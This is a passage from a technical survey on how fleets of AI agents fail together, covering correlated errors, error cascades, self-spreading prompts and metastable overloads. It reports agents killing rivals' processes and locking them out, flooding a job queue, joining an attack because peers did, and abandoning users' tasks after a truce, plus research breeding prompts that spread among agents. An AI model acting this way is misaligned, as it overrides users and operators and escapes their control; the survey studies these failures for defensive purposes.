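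Agreement is higher still in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the effect, because they offer few wrong answers and often include one designed to look correct.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the errors of 38 models on ten sets of tests. They scored each pair's agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, correcting for how tempting each wrong answer was, which they estimated from other models. They also measured how different two models were by how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to their writing. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different scored 0.086, a 48% drop, but even the most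 different pairs shared more errors than chance would explain. Whether the models' answers differed in meaning made almost no difference to the score.

Correlations can also be expressed as a number of independent opinions. If $n$ models' errors have an average correlation $\rho$, their average opinion is about as steady as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent models, and this can never exceed $1/\rho$. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to nine language models that graded text. With a correlation of 0.391, they were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of further judges would bring the total above 2.6. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were worth 1.6. Forecasts seem to be worse: *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77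 among three older models from rival companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

These figures describe how steady an average is, but they cannot give the chance that nearly all agents fail together, as the third fleet above shows. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that this holds for any group of three or more models. Chen also found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, though even the low end is above the prediction. Some of the 17 may be mistakes in the test, because a faulty answer key would look exactly like a shared error.

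None of this is direct evidence about rare failures in fleets of agents, because the models answered questions one at a time, without tools or other agents, and often made errors. How many frequent errors two models share may not predict how many rare ones they share.

### Agents that act alike

Anthropic has observed fleets of agents, but only in its own experiments and mostly without counting how often each result occurred. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branches the same name. In another, agents wrote short stories on any subject, and several of them, in several separate runs, chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another.

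Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. The agents, which could communicate, all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which ruined their scores.

According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their model, their context (everything they have read so far) and the software around them. When these are alike, the agents act alike, even if they have a vast range of options. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the request to name a branch was an input with $\theta$ of about 0.6.

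Unlike the errors on the test questions, the name was a good choice in itself, and it caused trouble only because so many agents picked it. Removing errors from a model would not prevent this kind of common-cause failure. It might make it worse, if training steers every agent towards the same best answer when they need to do different things.

### Does mixing models help?

Operators can reduce this risk by running the fleet on several models. Suppose an operator divides the 100 agents from the earlier example equally among five models, each with its own trigger that occurs once in 1,000 runs. If the triggers are independent, losing at least 50 agents takes three triggers in the same run, which happens about once in 100 million runs. But a smaller failure, of about 18 agents, now happens once in 200 runs. The change is well worth making for an operator who can survive losing 18 agents but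 not 50.

The benefit of using several models depends almost entirely on how many triggers they share. If a tenth of each model's triggers affect all five models, the chance of losing half the fleet is about 1 in 10,000, and adding a sixth or a tenth model does not lower it. If half are shared, the chance is 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a single model.

Nobody has measured that share for severe failures in fleets, but correlations on test questions suggest it may be substantial. Tieman and Markou's most different pairs of models kept about half the excess agreement of the most similar pairs. Mixing models could help more than this suggests, because even the most similar pairs were different models, whereas a single-model fleet consists of copies. But changing only the provider may achieve little. In Chen's smaller group of 15 models, errors on one mix of tests had an average correlation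 of 0.53 within a provider's family and 0.46 across families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Mixing models can also lower quality if it brings in weaker ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Chen found that a diverse group did better than a uniform one when the models were equally good. The sensible course is to choose a few strong models that fail on different questions, and to test directly whether they do, because different brand names do not guarantee it.

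The case for diversity is strongest for monitors, the models that check other agents' work. A monitor that shares the agents' blind spot will miss the failure that affects them all. Kim and colleagues found a mild version of this in models that graded other models' answers. The graders marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same error, and their grades were often especially inflated for models from their own company. Anderson recommends using monitors from a different model family than the agents, which he says is still unusual.

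Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and so different contexts, and presumably won't all be Claudes. This is reasonable for choices such as a branch name, where small differences in context could change what an agent picks. The argument is weaker when something like a false alert or a broken tool gives every agent the same new context. Anthropic still expects agents that face the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. Small variations may not be enough either. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a model's prompt or the randomness of its sampling did not stop its outputs from being too similar.

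Even if every agent in a fleet runs a different model, the fleet's losses might not fall below a certain level. Nagaraj and Lee prove this for agents that respond to one another, so that each agent's loss includes a share of its peers' average loss. If that share rises for every agent in bad runs, their losses rise together even though they have no model, prompt or tool in common. In their illustration, the share is 10% in normal runs and 60% in the 3% of runs that are bad. The average loss over the worst 5% of runs (the expected shortfall) is then 0.29, compared with 0.17 over all runs.

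The result depends on the assumption that agents rely more on their peers under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture. They cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals. But models told to maximise profit started copying others when doing so was profitable, so the tendency to copy depends partly on the operator's prompt. The experiment did not vary stress. Nagaraj and Lee propose repeating it with short deadlines or conflicting evidence to test whether this floor is real.

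## When does one agent's error spread through a fleet?

A cascade, in which one agent's error triggers others, may die out at once or spread through the whole fleet. In the simplest models, the outcome depends mainly on the reproduction number R, a term from epidemiology that here means the average number of further errors that one error directly triggers.

### The branching process

A branching process starts with a single error. That error triggers a random number of further errors, each of those triggers a random number of its own, and so on. The basic model assumes that all errors behave independently and follow the same probabilities, and that there are always more agents to affect.

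On average, the first error triggers R errors, those trigger $R^2$, and those trigger $R^3$. For R below 1, the average size of the whole cascade, counting the first error, is therefore

$$1+R+R^2+R^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-R}.$$

At R = 0.5 the average cascade has 2 errors, and at R = 0.9 it has 10.

The average says little about the largest cascades. To get the whole distribution, suppose that the number of errors each error triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events. The probability that a cascade has exactly $n$ errors is then

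$$P(T=n)=\frac{e^{-Rn}(Rn)^{n-1}}{n!}\approx\frac{1}{R\sqrt{2\pi}}\,n^{-3/2}\,e^{-n/n_c},\qquad n_c=\frac{1}{R-1-\ln R},$$

where the approximation holds for large $n$. The factor $n^{-3/2}$ falls slowly, so large cascades are fairly common until the size reaches about $n_c$, where the exponential factor cuts them off. Near R = 1 this cutoff is roughly $2/(1-R)^2$, so halving the distance between R and 1 makes it about four times as large. It is 187 errors at R = 0.9 and almost 20,000 at R = 0.99.

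| R | Average size | Chance of at least 100 errors | Chance of at least 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 in 100 billion | 2 in $10^{88}$ |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 4.1% | 0.15% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| 1 | infinite | 8.0% | 2.5% |

If a fleet started 100,000 cascades a year, about one of them would reach 1,000 errors at R = 0.9, and about 1,700 would at R = 0.99.

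At R = 1, every cascade in the model ends, but sizes vary so much that the average is infinite. Above 1, some cascades never end (18% at R = 1.1 and 58% at R = 1.5). In a real fleet, such a cascade would continue until it ran out of agents or something stopped it.

R can rise without any agent getting worse. If each error reaches $c$ other agents and misleads each of them with probability $p$, then R = $cp$. Doubling the number of agents that read each message doubles R. This would take a fleet from R = 0.5, where large cascades practically never happen, to R = 1.

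### Networks of unequal agents

Agents in a fleet rarely have equal influence, since a coordinator that assigns work to twenty others can spread a mistake further than a worker that reports to one. To account for this, let $K_{ij}$ be the average number of errors among agents of type $j$ that one error by an agent of type $i$ directly triggers. These numbers form the transmission matrix. After many steps, the expected number of new errors is multiplied at each step by the matrix's largest eigenvalue. This eigenvalue replaces R, and cascades die out if it is below 1.

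Suppose that 1 agent in 50 is a coordinator. A coordinator's error misleads 20 workers on average, while a worker's error misleads 0.045 coordinators. The matrix is

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}0&20\\0.045&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and its largest eigenvalue is $\sqrt{20\times 0.045}$, or about 0.95. An operator who simply averaged over all the agents would get 0.44 and expect cascades of about two errors. In fact, a cascade that starts with a worker has 10 errors on average, and one that starts with a coordinator has 210. The simple average is misleading because coordinators make up a larger share of the agents in a cascade than of the fleet.

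Percolation theory gives a similar threshold for a fixed network in which each agent can fail only once. Imagine deciding in advance, for every connection, whether an error would cross it, and deleting the connections that it would not cross. A cascade then reaches exactly those agents that are still connected to the first one. In a large random network, a cluster that spans a sizeable share of the fleet appears once the probability of crossing a connection exceeds

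$$\frac{E[k]}{E[k^2]-E[k]},$$

where $k$ is an agent's number of connections. If every agent has 10 connections, the threshold is 11%. If half the agents have 2 and the other half have 18, the average is still 10 but the threshold falls to 6.5%.

Above the threshold, cascades tend to be either small or very large. In a large random network with R = 1.5 and a Poisson number of transmissions, 42% of cascades soon die out, and each of the others reaches about 58% of the fleet.

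Nagaraj and Lee apply a percolation threshold to agents that depend on one another's outputs. They add a second route, in which a compromised agent persuades its peers to behave harmfully. If persuasion alone is contagious enough to sustain a cascade, cutting the technical connections will not contain it. Their continuous-time version uses a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, and a largest eigenvalue again determines the threshold. These results are mathematical, and nobody has yet measured the transmission matrix of a working fleet.

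### Cascades in fleets of up to 512 agents

Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, measured how activity spreads in fleets of 8 to 512 language-model agents. They made about 98,000 runs on some 400 tasks in question answering, reasoning, coding and planning. The agents communicated in one of seven patterns, from a chain to a network linking every agent to every other. All agents in a fleet used the same model, usually GPT-4o-mini, and each run lasted 20 steps.

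They recorded about 1.5 million coordination events. In each event, an agent delegates a subtask or revises, contradicts or merges earlier claims. A cascade consists of all the events that descend from one original claim.

Most cascades were small and a few were very large, up to 1,320 events. A truncated power law, $x^{-\alpha}e^{-x/x_c}$, fitted the sizes better than the alternatives Venkatesh and Cui tried, and it has the same general shape as the branching formula above. The average size of the largest cascade grew roughly as $N^{0.85}$, where $N$ is the number of agents, which makes it about 34 times larger in a fleet of 512 than in a fleet of 8. Planning tasks and densely connected networks had the heaviest tails.

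Venkatesh and Cui attribute the large cascades to two tendencies. Claims that had already drawn responses went on to draw more, and merging did not keep up with branching. Merges fell from 19% of events in a cascade of median size to 8% in the largest 1% of cascades, while delegations and contradictions rose from 51% to 79%. Success was highest at moderate levels of activity, and 68% of the most intense runs failed.

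This last figure is the study's closest measure of harm, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. About 52% of all GPT-4o-mini runs failed, so the most intense runs were only moderately worse. Hard tasks may also cause both long arguments and failure, although an experiment that forced agents to merge more often did raise success rates. The size of a cascade does not measure harm, because a cascade of 1,000 events may be productive delegation and revision on a large job, and a single wrong deletion may be disastrous.

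The growth with fleet size is also hard to interpret, because larger fleets got more work. By the published formula, a fleet of 8 had 5 tasks and a fleet of 512 had 105. More tasks mean more cascades, and the largest of many cascades tends to be bigger even if they all spread in the same way. Venkatesh and Cui note that extreme value theory predicts growth as $N^{0.82}$ for their fitted exponent, close to the 0.85 they measured. But that prediction assumes only that a larger fleet has more cascades, all drawn from the same distribution, so it gives no reason to think that errors spread more easily in larger fleets.

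The statistical fit has problems too. Venkatesh and Cui state that the exponent $\alpha$ stays between 2 and 3 under all conditions, but 5 of the 64 exponents in their breakdown by task and network fall outside that range. Four of them are below 2, where a power law without a cutoff would have an infinite average.

The fit is worst for the largest cascades. For GPT-4o-mini, the fitted cutoff $x_c$ is 57 events, which implies fewer than one cascade in the whole dataset should reach 500 events. Yet the tail contains cascades of 1,203 different sizes between 8 and 1,320 events, so at least 700 cascades must have reached 500. Pooling small and large fleets in one fit may explain part of this mismatch. The published tables also give different numbers of cascades, about 411,000 in one and 170,000 in another.

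Venkatesh and Cui suggest that fleets operate near the critical point (R = 1), but they give no estimate of R. A simple branching process near that point would have an exponent of 1.5, but their exponent for whole cascades is 2.22. If that figure is right, some other process is involved, perhaps the attraction to popular claims that they describe.

The four models tested, GPT-4o-mini and three others used for comparison, all date from 2024 and are weak by current standards. The smallest had much shorter cascades, of at most 440 events. Current agents might therefore sustain longer ones, or they might be better at merging their work. The broad finding that cascade sizes vary enormously is believable, but applying the exponents to a modern fleet would be a mistake.

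### Passing on errors and ideas

An error can also shrink as it moves from agent to agent. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tracked unsupported claims through 500 chains on ten topics, half with two agents and half with three. Each agent read the original question and all earlier answers before writing its own. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported content, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the third.

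From one agent to the next, 35.2% of the tracked claims were corrected, 19.4% became less wrong, 21.3% stayed the same, 7.3% got worse, and most of the rest were deleted. Some of the improvement came with a loss of true content, and factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

The main runs can't show how much of the improvement came from passing the text along. Their averages imply that the models always appeared in the same order, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The last agent may simply have been the model least prone to unsupported claims.

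A smaller comparison by Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order of the models. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, compared with about 0.42 when that model went first. This suggests that reading earlier answers helps and accounts for a little over half of the drop in the main runs.

A chain can't show an explosive cascade, because each agent has only one reader and R can't exceed 1. In these chains, about 29% of the claims survived unchanged or got worse. If every reader in a fleet behaved like the next agent in a chain, R would be about 0.29 for an error with one reader and 1.14 for an error with four. A process that filters out most errors in a chain could therefore still let them multiply in a fleet where every agent reads everything.

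In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread by getting each agent to pass them on. In one set of experiments, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. The researchers prompted one agent to hold and promote an idea. That agent could only send messages. To find prompts that spread ideas well, the researchers had a language model rewrite the prompts over many generations and kept the most successful. They counted another agent as infected only if its own memory file clearly advocated the idea.

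An idea calling for AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, generally spread more easily. When the first agent could contact only one other agent, ideas rarely reached the rest of the team.

A second set of experiments came closer to measuring R. Agents met in pairs, and after each meeting they forgot the conversation and kept only their files. The messages asked agents to take an action, such as running an installation script from an unknown source, and to pass the request on. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that if each meeting transmits the idea with probability $p$, the idea will tend to spread exponentially once each infected agent meets more than $1/p$ others.

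The first agent in these chains infected its partner in 61% of meetings. Of the agents infected later, 88% had saved the message in a file that becomes part of their standing instructions, and they passed it on in 55% of meetings. The other 12% had saved it elsewhere and passed it on in only 17% of meetings, mostly because they ignored it when they next ran. Together, the later agents passed it on in about 50% of meetings, so R, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects, passes 1 when each meets about two new agents. After a small early drop, the rate stayed fairly constant from one generation to the next.

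These rates come from messages bred to spread among susceptible models. A paragraph warning agents about self-spreading ideas made them almost completely immune, even after the researchers tried to breed messages that would overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the message from their files. Agents with tasks to do were also less likely to pass a message on, mainly because they got distracted. A more capable model is not always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune without a warning, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

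Papadopoulos and colleagues also built an imitation social network, where the same breeding methods failed to produce a message that spread. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, they found several attempts, but none was very successful. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. Anderson suggests the results may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate ideas that would arise and spread naturally. Another reason for caution is that an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong figure in a report, carries no instruction to copy itself, so a warning about self-spreading ideas might not stop it.

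Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested a subtler kind of transmission. Some language models associate particular numbers with unrelated concepts; one small model, for example, associates 613 with lions. The researchers told the first of six agents in a chain to love such a number, then asked each agent for its favourite animal. Averaged over ten such numbers, the first agent named the lion 427 times as often as the model normally would, and the sixth named it 3.1 times as often.

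Talking about any number raised the rate somewhat, so random numbers are a fairer baseline. Compared with that baseline, the sixth agent was 2.1 times as likely to name the lion. The effect at the sixth agent was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested.

Weckbecker and colleagues also chose numbers that made a model more or less truthful. Accuracy differed between the two groups by an average of 1.0 percentage point at the first of three agents and 0.4 at the third. These effects are small, and a fleet with several models would probably weaken them further because the associations differ between models. But fewer than 1% of the conversations mentioned the target animal, so a filter for suspicious content would miss nearly all of them.

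### Where simple contagion fails

In the branching model, an agent either catches an error from one contact or does not. The bias that Weckbecker and colleagues studied instead weakened with each step. Other behaviour may spread to an agent only after several contacts. According to Anderson, an agent in the Hugging Face incident reasoned that it should continue the attack because of "peers doing it", which suggests that the number of participants mattered as well as what any one of them wrote.

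Suppose each agent in a very large fleet watches 10 random others and adopts a behaviour once at least two of them have. One agent alone can recruit nobody, so a test that starts with a single agent would measure R = 0. The behaviour stops at about 0.7% of the fleet if 0.5% of the agents start it, but spreads to the entire fleet if 1% do. Experiments on pairs of agents, such as those of Papadopoulos and colleagues, cannot detect this kind of spread.

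R falls when agents fix some of the errors they receive. If they also warn others, the correction itself spreads and competes with the error. R also falls as a cascade runs out of unaffected agents. A value measured early in a cascade may therefore be too high for later stages, and a value measured when agents had time to check their work may be too low for a busy period.

The model is harder to apply to a shared environment, because one error can reach many agents at once. In the coding experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, some infected agents wrote programs that copied their message into every file in the shared folder.

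When agents share an environment, even an accurate value of R may badly understate the risk of a large cascade. Suppose each error has a 0.5% chance of getting into a shared file, where it misleads 100 agents, and otherwise triggers no further errors. R is 0.5 and the average cascade has 2 errors, as in the Poisson example, but the chance of a cascade of at least 100 errors is 0.5% instead of 2 in 100 billion.

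Shared causes also make R hard to estimate from records of real failures. If a bad update makes fifty agents fail within a minute, the count of failures over time will look like that of a very contagious error, even though no agent influenced another. New agents joining a fleet can have the same effect. To tell these cases apart, an operator needs logs of what each agent read before it failed, including messages, files and web pages.

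## How can a fleet tip into a bad state and stay there?

A cascade dies out once each error triggers, on average, fewer than one more. Other failures, called metastable failures, persist without spreading any further because the bad state recreates the conditions that sustain it. The idea comes from research on distributed systems, which are services that run on many computers at once. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes these failures as black swans, meaning severe outliers that nothing in a system's past points to and that are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

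### Overload that feeds itself

A hypothetical server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. It answers them in order of arrival. The programs sending the requests wait one second for an answer, then give up and try again, up to two more times.

Now the server stops for three seconds. When it restarts, 4,200 requests are waiting, half of them first attempts and half retries. The server needs 4.2 seconds to work through them, so a request that arrives at the restart gets its answer more than three seconds too late. The server gets no signal when a sender gives up, so it uses all its capacity on answers that nobody is waiting for. Every new request now fails three times, which raises the load to 2,100 requests a second. The queue grows by 1,100 requests a second even though the original fault is gone.

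A half-second stop would leave 350 requests waiting, but none would time out, and the queue would clear in just over a second. Without retries, even the queue left by the three-second stop would clear in seven seconds.

The overload lasts because senders retry and the server spends capacity on requests whose senders have given up. If it could skip those requests, it would complete up to 1,000 useful requests a second, more than the 700 that arrive, and the backlog would shrink.

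Let $\lambda$ be the number of new requests a second, $C$ the server's capacity and $m$ the number of retries. The server copes in normal times if $\lambda<C$, but once every attempt fails it stays overloaded if $\lambda(1+m)>C$. Both conditions hold when

$$\frac{C}{1+m}<\lambda<C.$$

In the example, this range runs from 333 to 1,000 requests a second. Below 333, the server recovers from any temporary fault by itself. Within the range, it can run normally for years and then collapse after a single fault. To get it out of the bad state, an operator has to clear the queue or reduce new requests to below 333 a second, less than half the load the server was handling easily before the fault.

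Operators accept this danger because staying in the safe range would leave most of the capacity they pay for unused. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle and may be too slow to refill the cache.

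Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, though some are only plausible cases because the reports varied in detail. Retries sustained more than half of the 21 failures. Engineers' errors, such as faulty configuration changes and hidden bugs, made up about 45% of the triggers, and about 45% of the failures had more than one trigger. The outages lasted from about ten minutes to more than three days, and in over 55% of cases engineers had to cut the load directly. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in the decade before the study were metastable, but this is a share of severe outages and doesn't measure how often a service fails in this way. The lease renewals that prolonged the 2025 outage followed the same pattern.

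Huang and colleagues also found that a system's capacity can fall and stay down without any extra load. At Twitter, for example, automatically clearing unused memory took up more and more of the servers' processing time. In their experiments, whether a system tipped depended on how vulnerable it already was and on the size and duration of the fault.

Brooker (2021) recommended the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, since such problems were already well known in control engineering, health care and operations research. Newer work tries to identify the danger before a failure occurs. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) sketches a simple model that predicts whether a system has metastable states, and *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulators to predict when a service is vulnerable.

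This affects the exceedance curve because the loss no longer depends much on the size of the fault. After a three-second stop, an outage can last three hours if nobody cuts the load in that time.

### Agents that flood a queue

In the worst reported run of Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. A fleet of just 22 programs, each polling 30 times a second, would make that many requests in about an hour.

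The run resembles the retry example, since failed requests led to more requests. But Anthropic doesn't report whether a temporary fault started the flood, or whether the flood would have continued after such a fault ended. An experimenter could find out by stopping all the polling programs for a minute and seeing whether the agents restarted them. The figures come from one run, possibly an extreme one.

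Agents may be harder to protect than ordinary software because they can amplify load without a built-in limit. The programs in the retry example can at most triple the load, because their code allows only two retries. An agent whose requests aren't getting through can write a faster program or run several copies of it, so the operator has to impose any limit from outside.

Each agent may also have good reason to flood the queue. Suppose 20 agents poll at the same rate and the system accepts jobs in proportion to requests, so that each agent gets 5% of the places. An agent that doubles its rate gets 9.5%. If all of them double their rates, each is back at 5% and the load has doubled. An agent that halves its rate while the others keep theirs drops to 2.6%. If polling has no downside for the agents, no restrained polling rate is stable in this example, and the fleet will drift into flooding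 the queue without any trigger. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' prompts, their motives and the model's willingness to collaborate.

### Two stable states

Other situations have both a good and a bad equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The standard example is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, and either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

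Suppose each agent in a fleet either maintains a shared code library or works alone on private files. The shared library is worth more, but only if the other agents maintain it too. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

| | Other agent shares | Other agent works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Share** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Work alone** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If a share $x$ of the fleet maintains the library and agents meet at random, sharing earns $4x$ on average and working alone earns 3, so sharing is better only when $x$ is above 3/4. If 80% share, the rest earn more by joining them. If only 70% share, the sharers earn more by working alone, and the library is abandoned even though all the agents would earn more if they all shared.

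Anthropic saw both kinds of behaviour when it had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a game over 12 hours. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely by keeping to their own files. Agents running Sonnet 5 worked on one another's files and still got most changes accepted. The experiment only loosely matches the stag hunt, because behaviour differed by model, whereas identical agents in a stag hunt can end up in either state depending on how they start.

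### How long until enough agents err at once?

Suppose a fleet of 10 agents starts with everyone sharing. In each round, every agent chooses the action that would have scored best against the previous round's mix, but has a 1% chance of mistakenly doing the opposite. If two agents make mistakes in the same round, 80% of the fleet is still sharing, and in the next round the fleet returns to sharing. If three do, only 70% is still sharing, and the whole fleet then switches to working alone.

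The fleet collapses when three or more of its 10 agents make a mistake in the same round, which happens in about 1 round in 8,800. To recover, it needs at least eight agents to err in the same round, which happens about once in 230 trillion rounds. The fleet would therefore work well for thousands of rounds, collapse in a single round, and effectively never recover by itself.

Two classic papers in stochastic evolutionary game theory, which studies populations that adapt but sometimes err, established the general result. They are *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* by Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* by Young (1993). If each agent errs independently with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and leaving a state takes at least $k$ simultaneous mistakes, the expected wait grows in proportion to

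$$\varepsilon^{-k},$$

which is exponential in $k$. As mistakes become rarer, a population with two such states spends almost all of its time in the one that takes more mistakes to leave. Here that is working alone, although sharing pays more.

In this model $k$ is a fixed share of the fleet, just over a quarter, so large fleets look extremely safe. The last column of the table adds the shared trigger from the earlier example of 100 agents. The trigger occurs once in 1,000 rounds, and the average error rate is again 1%.

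| Fleet size | Mistakes needed to tip | Average wait, independent mistakes | Average wait, shared trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 8,800 rounds | 920 rounds |
| 30 | 8 | 2.1 billion rounds | 1,000 rounds |
| 50 | 13 | 400 trillion rounds | 1,000 rounds |

A shared trigger removes nearly all the protection that a fleet gets from its size. The wait before a fleet tips grows exponentially with its size when many separate accidents have to coincide, but a shared trigger needs to occur only once. Agents that run on one model with similar instructions are obvious candidates for sharing a trigger, like those that betrayed one another simultaneously in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma.

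Anderson draws a similar conclusion from the Hugging Face incident. He argues that AI companies should give more weight to "sudden turns", in which a large group of agents starts to misbehave together because of something in their situation. This can happen even if no agent was hiding a lasting goal, so evidence that models have no such goals would not rule one out.

Correlation can also help a fleet recover. Ten agents that make mistakes independently would take trillions of rounds to return to sharing, but one instruction that reaches them all could bring them back in a single round if they all follow it.

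A large fleet can also tip quickly with independent mistakes if its agents respond only to their neighbours. In a ring of 50 agents, for example, each agent might watch only the two beside it. If two adjacent agents err together, the agent on either side of the pair sees only one of its two neighbours sharing, so it stops sharing too, and the change spreads round the ring. Two adjacent agents err together about once in 200 rounds, whereas the fleet in which every agent responds to the overall mix tips about once in 400 trillion rounds.

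All these waiting times come from a model with made-up payoffs and error rates, in which agents react mechanically to the last round. Real agents can talk and plan ahead. Nobody has measured $\varepsilon$ or $k$ for a working fleet.

### Three agents with incompatible goals

In an Anthropic experiment, agents got into a bad state and sometimes got out of it. In each four-hour episode, three copies of the same model were told to move one program to three different languages. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

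Each agent found that something kept undoing its work. All the models tested soon assumed deliberate sabotage and began to protect their own versions and disrupt the others'. Each agent's defence looked like an attack to its rivals and gave them a reason to escalate. The agents also wrote scripts to kill competing processes, and these could continue the conflict without any agent making a new decision, much as automatic retries prolong an overload.

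Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent settles the matter by taking away the others' access.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refuse to take part any longer.
- **Truce:** all the agents agree to a resolution, whether by standing down or in some other way.
- **Not settled:** the conflict is still going on after four hours.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, so at most about three runs had any of the other three endings. Dozens of runs with the two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, were still unresolved when time ran out, while most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

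Agents usually reached a truce by leaving each other messages in files or in the notes attached to code changes. Once they understood that the others simply had different instructions, many apologised, removed their hostile programs and asked for a person to step in.

A run's final label leaves out some of the harm. Anthropic counted some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 as truces even though one agent had first won by force and later reversed what it had done. An operator who measures severity by disruption during the run would score these runs worse than one in which no agent locked another out.

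A truce may also fail the users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest over which language gave the fastest program. The agent assigned to Rust expected to win and took care not to seem to choose a measure that favoured it. The losing agents then abandoned the tasks their users had set. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) argues that the agents had taken over a decision that belonged to the users, two of whom got nothing they had asked for. It would have been better for the agents to stop and ask a person.

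The 98% truce rate does not apply to ordinary use. *The Agents Called a Truce* points out that the researchers deliberately set incompatible tasks and gave the agents full control of the shared machine, two conditions that rarely occur together. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but gives no details. The rate describes only what happens once such a conflict has begun, and 120 runs are too few to estimate even that precisely. If two runs failed to end in a truce, the true rate of other endings could plausibly be as high as 6%.

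### Do better models solve the problem?

The high truce rate of Mythos 5 is evidence that they help. Anthropic found a similar gain in a test where four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among individual agents. Over 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. But a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so even the best group did worse because the facts were divided.

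However, more capable models did not always settle the conflict more peacefully. Anthropic reports that Mythos-class models were not strictly better at breaking out of the conflict and often locked out their rivals first. A model that is better at carrying out its plans can also use force sooner. Anthropic suspects that it also matters whether a model considers how others will react and whether it has the judgement to stop and defer to a person. All the models were Claudes that differed in training as well as ability, so the experiment can't separate the effects of training from those of ability.

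Results from other companies' models also suggest that the problem remains. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks such as sharing a computing budget or placing a group food order. In all four of its environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents stalled as teams grew, and some overrode other users' requests. The failures were simulated and mostly low-stakes, and the study compared one agent with several rather than weaker models with stronger ones, but it does show that frontier models still perform worse when they have to coordinate.

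The remedies that worked for Paliskara and colleagues changed the setup the agents worked in, and they differed by task. When agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped. For food orders, requiring agents to read their messages before ordering fixed more failed orders than running the task again.

How much a better model reduces rare failures depends on which mistakes it removes. In the stag hunt with 50 agents, halving the rate of independent mistakes would make the average wait for a collapse caused by those mistakes nearly 7,000 times longer. But if the shared trigger still came once in 1,000 rounds, the average wait for a collapse from any cause would stay at about 1,000 rounds.

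## How often do fleets fail, and what do clean runs prove?

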